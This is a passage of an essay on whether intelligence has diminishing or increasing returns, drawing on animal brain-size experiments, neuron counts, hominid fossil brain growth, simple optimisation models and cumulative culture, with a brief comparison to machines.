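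A team led by Alexander Kotrschal at Stockholm University bred guppies for brain size instead. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after its death, so the team let each pair breed first. They then bred one group from the young of parents with unusually large brains for their body length, and another from the young of parents with unusually small ones. By the third generation, brain size differed by up to 14% between the groups. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a task that involved telling numbers apart. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed the inference from larger brains to better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

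*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether larger brains helped the fish survive. The researchers put 800 guppies, half of them large-brained and half small-brained, into each of six artificial streams and added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies. After thirteen weeks, about 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained females. Among males, 38% of the large-brained and 40% of the small-brained fish survived, a difference that could easily be chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may make them easier for predators to spot.

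Without predators, the small-brained fish lived longer. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept 60 guppies, each alone in a tank with plenty of food. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and the small-brained fish 1,274 days, or 22% longer. Large-brained guppies also have smaller guts and fewer young. In *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016) transplanted scales between fish and found that the large-brained ones had a weaker first-line immune response.

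How much these effects matter depends on where the fish live. In a stream where half the guppies die within months, few would live long enough for a large brain to shorten their lives. Smaller broods matter everywhere. A female whose chance of survival is 15% higher has more young overall only if her broods are less than about 13% smaller. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that brains grow at the expense of guts, was wary of applying the guppy results to other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she asked for similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

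### Clever individuals in the wild

Breeding experiments change animals' genes, but the animals usually stay in a laboratory. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues raised pheasant chicks in Devon, England, to find out how learning ability affects survival outdoors. They tested the chicks at four to five weeks old. In one year, the chicks learned that mealworms were under the covers at the far end of a board, and then had to learn that the worms had moved to the near end. In the other, a different group had to switch from blue-edged wells to green-edged ones. At ten weeks, the team moved the birds to an open-topped pen on a farm where foxes lived.

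Of 154 pheasants, 76 were alive after 60 days. The survivors had been about 30% slower than the others at reversing what they had learned. Learning the original rule quickly helped heavy birds survive but was associated with a higher risk of death in light ones. Madden and colleagues doubt that the brain's energy use explains the results, because the fast learners were no lighter than the slow ones and none of the dead birds they found had starved. They suggest that where people fill the feeders every day, a bird is safer keeping to one feeder than exploring.

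This result is not very secure. The effect of reversal speed was about the same size in both years, but when the team analysed each year separately, it was statistically significant only in 2014. The team also scored each bird on how much it improved between its first 15 choices and its last 15, so a bird that made few mistakes at the start would count as slow.

Bumblebees are a similar case. In *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees is negatively correlated with lifetime resource collection*, Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) measured how quickly 85 bees learned which colour of artificial flower held a reward. They then fitted the bees with radio tags and let them forage around a university campus west of London. The 49 bees that foraged regularly made 4,619 trips. Fast and slow learners brought back nectar and pollen at similar rates and made about the same number of trips a day. But the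 fast learners foraged for fewer days, probably because they died sooner, so they collected less over their lives.

An earlier study by Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka had suggested the opposite, because slow-learning colonies collected 40% less nectar than fast-learning ones. That study took place in a city, where flowers may be harder to find. It also compared whole colonies, and it tested learning in some bees and measured foraging in others. Evans and colleagues measured both in the same bees, so their result is stronger evidence about individuals, but it covers only one landscape.

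Wild grey mouse lemurs that scored better on cognitive tests lived longer. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, caught 198 of them in Madagascar and tested their problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and grasp of cause and effect. The finding is based on average scores for the 147 that completed at least three of the tests. Heavier animals and keen explorers also lived longer, even though the explorers did worse on the tests. Careful and bold lemurs may therefore do about equally well. Scores on the different tests were not correlated, so there was no sign of a general factor like *g* in humans.

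Rochais, Schradin and Pillay tested 143 mice in a dry region of southern Africa (*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, 2023). Survival was correlated with problem-solving and self-control, but not with a combined measure of general intelligence.

In most comparisons between species, those with larger brains do better in unfamiliar surroundings. Kotrschal and colleagues cite two studies in which large-brained bird species were better at colonising cities. Large-brained mammals, birds and reptiles are also more likely to establish themselves when people release them in a new region, although large-brained fish are not.

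Cognition plausibly benefits animals when food and danger keep changing, but does little for them when a simple habit works. Pheasants with full feeders had little to gain from flexibility, whereas a bird that moves into a city has to find new food and nest sites. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and none of these field studies put equally clever animals into both stable and changing habitats. Madden and colleagues also point out that researchers may be less likely to look for, or to publish, cases where cleverness did harm.

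We would expect small and mixed effects in any case, because selection tends to stop favoring more ability once the burden of a little more cancels the benefit. The field studies therefore show how a little more ability affects a pheasant or a lemur, but not what ten times as much would do.

### Why some lineages grew larger brains and others did not

According to the *expensive-brain hypothesis*, a larger brain can be useful and still fail to evolve if the animal cannot fuel it. A brain needs a steady supply of energy even in a famine, and a young animal has to feed its brain long before it is skilled enough to find that much food. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), van Schaik, Song and colleagues argue that parents solve this problem by supplying large eggs, milk or meals. They cite a study of 1,176 bird species, in which species that feed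 their young for longer tended to have larger brains. Species whose chicks depend on food from their parents, such as crows, have larger brains for their size than species whose chicks feed themselves, such as pheasants.

In the same bird study, group size and lasting social bonds hardly predicted brain size once the researchers took parental feeding into account. This suggests that differences in brain size depend more on how much food parents can provide than on how demanding an animal's social life is. It also suggests one way intelligence can reinforce itself, because clever parents can find more food to support their young's brain growth.

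*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) extended the test to fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals, using 2,580 species to study newborn size and 1,059 to study body temperature. Species with large newborns or warm bodies tended to have large brains, and species with both had larger brains than the two separate effects would predict. A large brain is harder to sustain in a cold body because the brain's energy use falls less than the rest of the body's, so the brain takes a larger share of a smaller total.

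These obstacles may explain why larger brains did not evolve everywhere. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, reconstructed the evolution of brains and bodies in 1,504 mammal species. Only three orders (primates, carnivores and rodents) showed a lasting rise in brain size relative to what is usual for a body of that weight. The rise was strongest in primates, where it lasted more than 55 million years. Biologists had long believed that mammal brains in general tend to get larger over evolutionary time, and van Schaik and colleagues had cited such a trend as evidence that bigger brains are very often beneficial. The newer finding weakens that argument, though it doesn't show whether the other orders lacked the benefits or could not overcome the obstacles.

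Venditti and colleagues also found that brain mass rises less and less steeply as mammals get larger. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found the same pattern in 4,679 species from seven classes of animals. Its cause is still unknown. The pattern remained when Venditti and colleagues added resting metabolic rate to their model for 572 mammals, which suggests that a shortage of energy in large animals doesn't explain it.

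Some lineages have lost nervous tissue. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives inside crabs. Its free-swimming larva finds a host, but the adult female grows through the crab's body like a root, absorbs food directly and keeps only a small cluster of nerve cells. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca without large predators and had a brain about half the usual size for its weight.

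The koala is a less certain example. It eats eucalyptus leaves, which contain little energy, and has a small, smooth brain. Anatomists once reported that the brain filled only about 60% of the skull cavity, as if it had shrunk since the skull evolved, but a later scan of a living koala found a closer fit.

### What limits a bigger brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2011 that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in small and large brains alike, so energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain need about 516 kilocalories a day, roughly a quarter of a typical diet.

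A bigger brain devotes a larger share of its volume to long-distance wiring. In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared mammals from shrews to elephants and found that when the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, is ten times as large, the volume of white matter, which contains the long-distance wiring, is about 17 times as large. If every neuron had a direct link to every other, ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many links. Real brains need far fewer because each neuron connects to only a few thousand others, but some of those links have to cross a larger distance in a bigger brain.

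Distance also causes delay. A signal that travels at 5 metres per second, a typical speed for a thin insulated nerve fibre, takes 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In insulated fibres, speed rises in proportion to width. If a brain doubles in length, width and height, it has eight times the volume. A fibre that crosses it must be twice as long. To deliver its signal in the same time, it must also be twice as thick, so it takes up eight times the volume. The larger brain therefore has room for no more of these fast connections than the smaller one, unless they take space from neurons. As a result, either its signals take longer to cross or its parts work more independently.

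Smaller neurons would ease both problems, but random noise limits how small they can be. Neurons send signals by opening molecular gates called ion channels, and the random movement of molecules sometimes opens a channel when there is no signal to send. One open channel makes no difference in a thick fibre, but it can set off a false signal in a very thin one. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that false signals become too frequent in fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, close to the width of the thinnest fibres in real brains.

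Neurons get diminishing returns on the resources they use to reduce noise. A neuron can average over more channels, but the random error falls only with the square root of their number. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many channels, plus the membrane and energy to support them.

How much a lineage gains from a heavier brain also depends on how that brain is built. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains get larger, whereas in primates they stay about the same size. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms, compared with about 1.4 kilograms for the human brain.

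### Counting neurons in whales, elephants and people

The number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, seems to predict the mental abilities of primates better than brain weight. The same is true of the number of neurons in the corresponding part of a bird's brain. An elephant's brain contains about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a human's.

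Whales may be an exception. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. That was more than in any other mammal studied up to then, including humans. They counted cells in a sample of thin slices and scaled up to the whole brain, a method called *stereology*.

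*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) disputes such totals. The researchers prefer to dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in a small sample. They had predicted that a pilot whale's cortex would contain only about 3 billion neurons, based on the brains of hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales.

| Species | Cortical neurons estimated from slices | Cortical neurons estimated from dissolved tissue |
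|---|---|---|
| Human | About 20 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | – | About 8 billion |
| African elephant | – | 5.6 billion |
| Harbour porpoise | 15 billion | – |
| Minke whale | 13 billion | – |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion | About 3 billion (prediction) |

The two methods roughly agree for humans but differ twelvefold for the pilot whale, so a general fault in either method cannot explain the whole disagreement. The lower figure is a prediction from other species and would be wrong if whale brains had departed from their relatives' pattern. The higher figure depends on correctly sampling a very large, thin, folded cortex. The number will stay uncertain until someone uses both methods on the same pilot whale brain.

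If the higher figure is right, an animal without hands can have more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human and still not develop language or technology. A whale's cortical neurons might also do less than a human's, or do different work, such as processing echoes. If the lower figure is right, humans have more cortical neurons than any other animal counted so far, which fits the idea that more neurons bring more ability. But we can't tell from that ranking whether the last few billion neurons added more ability than the first few billion.

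### Brain size and IQ

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants, and most reasonable ways of analysing them gave a correlation between brain volume and IQ in the mid-0.20s. At a correlation of 0.24, differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in IQ, and a person whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would score 3.6 points higher on average.

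Brain volume also correlates with test scores among siblings, so differences between families in wealth or diet can't fully explain the link. Van Schaik and colleagues note that researchers have found similar correlations among chimpanzees and within a species of thrush.

The correlation is too weak to support the idea that brain size is the main reason some people are cleverer than others. It also doesn't show what a much larger brain would do, because nearly all healthy adults have brains within about 30% of the average size, and IQ points measure a person's rank rather than an amount of ability. The correlation is compatible with either large gains or hardly any from doubling the size of the brain.

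### Which costs would a machine share?

Many of the burdens of intelligence in animals come from having a body that must grow, feed itself and reproduce. A computer has no birth canal to limit its size, and no gut or immune system competing with its processors for energy. A new copy of a trained program can start work with everything the original had learned, so it doesn't need years of parental feeding. Computers can also use far more energy than an animal can eat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 50 million brains use. We can therefore learn little about how large an artificial system can usefully become from evidence that a guppy or a bird could not sustain a larger brain.

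Energy still limits machines, because every practical computer turns power into heat and someone has to pay for the electricity and the cooling. Noise limits them too, but digital designs can reduce errors with less extra hardware than averaging would need. Suppose a component makes an error 1% of the time. If three such components do the same job and the machine takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.03%, provided their errors are independent. Tripling the hardware cuts errors more than thirtyfold, whereas averaging over three times as many ion channels would cut random error by a factor of only 1.7.

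Communication delay depends on distance in any system. Light in an optical fibre travels about 4,000 kilometres in the 20 milliseconds a nerve signal takes to cross 10 centimetres of brain, so a machine the size of a building can send signals between its parts much faster than a brain can. In a machine spread around the whole Earth, a signal would take about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side, so the most distant parts would be less closely coordinated than the two halves of a human brain.

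## What does the growth of the human brain show?

Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for about two million years, probably because the benefits of a larger brain outweighed the extra energy and time it needed. Whether this also means that intelligence has increasing returns depends on what else was changing, such as how well the brain worked and how easily our ancestors could find food.

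### The fossil record

A skull preserves the size of the brain it held. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles average volumes for *hominids*, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 millilitres (ml).

| Species | Approximate age in years | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
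| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.6 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.9–1.4 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.6–0.1 million | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–300,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, before 12,000 years ago | 300,000–12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
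| *Homo sapiens* today | – | 1,330 ml | Over 500 |

The brain began to grow rapidly only 2.1 million years ago. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) looked for changes in the growth rate across 981 skulls from the last 10 million years. Until 2.1 million years ago, brains grew by about 7% per million years. The rate then jumped to about 124%, and after 1.5 million years ago it fell to about 55%. Even the fastest rate was only 0.002% per generation.

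Growth was also uneven. Tattersall and colleagues point out that hominids began making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago without a matching increase in brain size. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of about 512 ml, was still alive about 300,000 years ago. But brains grew separately in at least three branches of the genus *Homo*, which suggests a widespread cause rather than a lucky accident.

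*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls using 1,000 versions of the family tree. It found that brain size increased gradually within each species, and faster in later species, with no jumps when new species appeared. This result depends on sorting the fossils into the right species. Tattersall and colleagues suspect that there were more species than anyone has recognised. If one named species was really two, and the larger-brained one replaced the other, the change would look like gradual growth within a single species.

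### Why better algorithms might have shrunk the brain

Yudkowsky infers the returns to intelligence from how selection divides an animal's energy among its organs. If an extra calorie used by the immune system led to more offspring than one used by the brain, selection would move energy from the brain to the immune system until an extra calorie led to the same number of offspring in either. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that it can do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The animal can then have a smaller brain and save the energy, or do more thinking.

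If thinking has sharply diminishing returns, brains should shrink as they become more efficient, because an animal that already outwits its prey gains little from more intelligence. Similarly, people whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when light bulbs become more efficient. But people with dim rooms may use so much more light that their bills go up, which economists call the *Jevons paradox*. Hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that extra neurons still added substantial ability and that extra ability still added substantial fitness.

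The argument assumes that the algorithms did improve. Yudkowsky thinks they did because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain to human size had been enough to make a human, the change would not have taken millions of years. The early stone tools support him a little, because they show new abilities without bigger brains. Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Whence Better Brains?*, he guesses that minor changes in the brain's organisation were enough to let humans accumulate culture, which he considers their main advantage over other primates.

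Yudkowsky also notes that human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large as that of *Australopithecus*. This counts against the idea that each substantial gain in ability needs many times more hardware. It is weaker evidence against milder forms of diminishing returns, since brain size did triple.

### A small model

A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the brain's growth. Suppose a brain of size *N* and efficiency *e* does *eN* units of useful thinking, and each unit of size reduces the number of offspring by *c*. Selection favours the size at which the extra thinking from one more unit of brain would add *c* offspring.

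Suppose that the benefit is log(*eN*). This equals log(*e*) + log(*N*), so greater efficiency adds the same amount to the benefit for every brain. One more unit of size adds 1/*N*, which equals the cost when *N* = 1/*c*. This best size doesn't depend on *e*, so better algorithms leave it unchanged.

If the benefit is the square root of *eN* instead, the best size is *e*/(4*c*²), which does rise with efficiency. The same is true of other powers between zero and one. If the benefit approaches a ceiling, for example as 1 − 1/(*eN*), the best size is 1/√(*ec*), which falls as efficiency rises.

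| Benefit of thinking | Best size if efficiency doubles | Best size if the cost per unit halves |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a ceiling, 1 − 1/(*eN*) | Falls by 29% | Rises by 41% |
| Logarithm of *eN* | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Square root of *eN* | Doubles | Quadruples |

The effect of better algorithms on brain size depends on how quickly the value of further thinking falls. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the total amount of thinking halves the value of the next unit. Better algorithms enlarge the brain if the value falls more slowly than this and shrink it if the value falls faster. Yudkowsky's inference is therefore correct as long as the biological burden of each unit of brain stayed the same, because brain growth would then rule out returns that diminish as fast as a logarithm or faster.

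Growth would still not show that returns increase, because the square root has diminishing returns too. The conclusion also depends on how the cost works. If each unit of brain removes a fixed percentage of offspring instead of a fixed number, and the benefit is proportional to *eN*, the best size is again 1/*c*. Better algorithms would then not make the brain grow, even with constant returns.

Size and efficiency reinforce each other if the model uses a square root, because a 1% improvement in the algorithms then brings twice the benefit in a brain four times as large. If the model uses a logarithm, the benefit is the same in both brains. Yudkowsky gives the example that paying a million dollars to improve every process by 1% makes sense for a billion-dollar company but not for one worth ten million. He thinks this kind of feedback loop may have helped the human brain to grow, but sees no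 way to measure it.

### Cheaper food

In every row of the table, the best brain size increases when brain tissue becomes less of a burden on the body. To triple the best size, the burden per unit of tissue would have to fall by two-thirds if the benefit grows as the logarithm of brain size, but by only 42% if it grows as the square root. A large enough fall would triple the best size even if the benefit approaches a ceiling.

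A large brain probably did become easier to sustain. Stone tools gave hominids access to meat and marrow, and cooking let them extract more energy from the same food. *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes an account in which cooking fuelled brain growth, and notes that diet seems to predict brain size in primates better than anything else. Cooking may have come too late to start this growth, because the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are only about a million years old. Better food from tools and hunting could have started it earlier.

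Since the effort needed to feed a brain was not fixed, growth alone does not rule out logarithmic returns. But it matters why food became easier to get. Hanson suggests that humans used their large brains to reach richer sources of energy, which then supported large brains. If so, intelligence itself made food easier to get, and the human brain is an example of a return on reinvestment. If the climate had made game more plentiful instead, the same growth would not be evidence of such a return.

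### Models of the energy budget

One way to separate these possibilities is to put measured energy use into a model and see what size of brain evolves. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), González-Forero and Gardner simulated females who divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. A female may have to find food alone, find it with a partner, compete with another individual for it, or team up with a partner against another pair.

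González-Forero and Gardner tried every mixture of the four tasks. The mixture that best matched human brain and body size was 60% solitary foraging, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller because partners could rely on each other's skills. Frequent competition could start an arms race that collapsed when clever rivals made food so hard to win that females did better to stop investing in brains and reproduce early.

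In the model, skill always had diminishing returns in energy, and a female's efficiency at getting food had a fixed maximum. Human-sized brains evolved only when returns diminished slowly, so that a young female who already had many skills still gained a lot by learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from other people may have kept returns from falling quickly. Their results show that a brain like ours can evolve without increasing returns.

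In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) used a later version of the model to follow brain evolution step by step. Selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model. Brains grew because the mutations that enlarged them also led to more follicles later in life. When he removed this link from the equations, brain size stopped evolving.

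This result follows from how the model defines fitness. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so a skill can affect the number of offspring only by bringing in energy to grow follicles. The brain is still useful to its owner, even though the result makes it sound like a useless by-product. González-Forero notes that one could modify the model so that selection favours skill directly.

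*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model with fossils. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species, but this is weak evidence because the mixture of tasks for each species was chosen to best match those sizes. The simulated evolution leading to those sizes fits less well. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size hundreds of thousands of years too early, and the simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles. The model therefore shows that diminishing returns could have been enough for large brains to evolve, but not that our ancestors faced them.

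### Rivals, mates and chance

Brains can also grow because individuals gain by being cleverer than their neighbours, even if cleverness brings little more food. Suppose ten men each bring home between 100 and 109 meals a month, and the best provider fathers half of the group's children while the others share the rest equally. The man who brings home 109 meals provides about 1% more food than the man who brings home 108, but has nine times as many children. Yudkowsky accepts that rewards inflated by sexual selection would not carry over to a machine working on a scientific problem.

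The energy models are evidence against competition for food between individuals as the main cause of brain growth. They do not test sexual selection, because their populations consist of females who reproduce by cloning and so do not compete for mates.

Some of the growth may be due to chance. University of Tübingen's *New publication* (2026) reports that Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati measured 87 fossil skulls in three dimensions and concluded that natural selection cannot explain the growth of the brain. The press release, University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), makes a weaker claim, that the trend may owe far less to directed selection than people had assumed. Pure chance would be a strange explanation for a threefold increase in an organ that uses so much energy, because selection would remove extra tissue that did nothing useful. Chance could play a larger part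 if the benefits of extra brain tissue roughly balanced its drawbacks over a wide range of sizes. In that case, the growth would be evidence that the benefits of larger brains made up for the drawbacks, but not that they greatly exceeded them.

### Has the growth stopped?

Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* both had larger brains on average than people today (see the table above). But Neanderthals were also heavier. González-Forero and Gardner use estimates of 66 kilograms for a Neanderthal woman and 51 for a modern one. Relative to what is usual for a mammal of the same weight, the modern brain is slightly larger than the Neanderthal brain.

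Yudkowsky takes the Neanderthals as a sign that something other than the birth canal stopped our brains from growing, and concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent times. *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study that dates the slowdown in brain growth to about 300,000 years ago and attributes it to energy and climate. Either explanation could apply whether or not a larger brain would have added much ability.

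DeSilva and colleagues found that human brains have shrunk, starting only 3,000 years ago. Their estimated rate implies a loss of about 11% since then. They suggest that as societies became more complex, people could rely on knowledge that was written down or remembered by others, so they didn't need such large brains. They compare this to ant colonies, which can make good decisions even though each ant has a very small brain.

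Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where farming and complex societies began at different times. Another 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not taken up farming. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the human skulls by century, they found no change in size over the past 300,000 years.

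DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives a single skull from one century as much weight as hundreds from another. They listed 19 earlier studies that had found a decrease, averaging 8.5%. Using a revised set of skulls, they put the average for *Homo sapiens* before 11,700 years ago at 1,458 ml. Most estimates for people today are between 1,300 and 1,350 ml.

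The average brain has therefore probably become smaller, but the date is much less certain. Part of the difference may come from the mix of sexes. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's, so if 70% of the old skulls were male and 50% of the recent ones, that alone would create a gap of nearly 30 ml. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that smaller bodies explain about 22 ml more. They reject a poorer farming diet as the cause because farming began long before their date for the decrease, 3,000 years ago, but this argument depends on that uncertain date.

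A smaller brain is not necessarily less able. In the model, the best size falls if brain tissue needs more resources, or if algorithms improve while the value of further thinking drops quickly. Yudkowsky mentions the second possibility, in which people could have stayed as clever or become cleverer as their brains shrank.

### Recent selection in DNA

Ancient DNA lets researchers look for recent selection without relying on skulls. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who had lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 people living today. They looked for gene variants that had steadily become more or less common. Variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores, higher household income and more years of schooling had tended to become more common. If brains were shrinking over the same period, brain size was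 falling while the genetic signs of ability were increasing.

Such studies use a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with a trait in modern industrial societies. A variant that correlates with long schooling now may act through patience, health or a wish to please teachers, and nobody knows what it did for a farmer 8,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues also say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past.

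Polygenic scores are also rough measures of ability in living people. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to build a score for education that accounted for only 12–16% of the differences in years of schooling. About half of the link disappeared when they took the parents' scores into account. Parents with high scores tend to raise their children differently as well as pass on different genes, so a child's score partly reflects upbringing. Scores also predict less well in populations unlike the one used to build them, which makes comparisons across thousands of years risky.

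### Children in Iceland and Sweden

In Iceland, selection now seems to work in the opposite direction. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that Icelanders with high genetic scores for education had fewer children and had them later, and the link was stronger in women. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so Kong and colleagues thought the full decline might be two or three times as fast. Even at three times the measured rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take more than 300 years.

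Swedish data show why a score for education is a poor substitute for a test of ability. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) linked the intelligence tests that Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 took for military service to how many children they later had. Men with higher scores had more children. In comparisons between brothers, which remove the effects of a shared upbringing, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while men in the highest group had only 0.09 more. This contradicts Hanson's claim that smarter people now have fewer children, at least for Swedish men of that generation.

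The two findings can both be true. The Icelandic score measures genes associated with education, which often delays parenthood, especially for women. The Swedish tests measured reasoning directly, but only in men. Swedish men with higher scores had more children, but this increase levels off above the average score. That looks like diminishing returns, although equal steps in IQ are not necessarily equal steps in ability.

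When people can choose how many children to have, the number they have is a poor measure of what their ability lets them do. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had one child, though many of his colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had ever met.

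## Did humans pull ahead through individual intelligence or shared knowledge?

Human brains have probably shrunk a little since the last ice age, yet people have since gone from making spears to building spacecraft. Something other than brain size must explain that part of the human lead over other animals. The usual explanation is *cumulative culture*, in which people pass on knowledge and tools and improve them over generations, eventually producing things that nobody could have invented alone. If shared knowledge also explains most of the rest of the lead, the gap between apes and people is poor evidence of what a more intelligent individual could do.

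Grace makes the case by comparing two imaginary people, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from the intelligence of everyone who lived between Alice's time and his own, including the people who invented shipping, refrigeration and banking, and from institutions that let millions of strangers work together.

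The comparison shows that shared knowledge can outweigh a large difference in ability between two humans. But it still takes a human mind to use most of that knowledge, since a chimpanzee living in Bob's flat could use almost nothing in it.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They disagree with Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that people adapt to new places mainly by reasoning about cause and effect, and that learning from others reduces the effort this takes.

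Boyd and colleagues treat stranded explorers as a natural experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. Yet the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to sew skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his crew survived.

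Franklin's men lacked skills that are hard to work out from scratch. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, smell the hole to check that the seal still used it, and probe its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then laid a bit of down over the opening and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test than Franklin's expedition. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning weakened Franklin's men, and there were about 130 of them to feed in a place where the Netsilik lived in small groups. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, most knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost the kayak, the fishing spear and the bow. People remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them. About 40 years later,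 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their falling population began to grow.

The people in these cases had similar intelligence but different knowledge, so the cases show that intelligence without knowledge is not enough. To test whether knowledge would be enough without human intelligence, researchers have to offer the same lessons to different species.

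### Apes and children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests were about objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others about people, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the overall scores and the scores on a few individual tests.

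| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests about objects | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All tests about people | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have scored higher on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved a special talent for learning from each other, and that children use it to acquire most other human skills.

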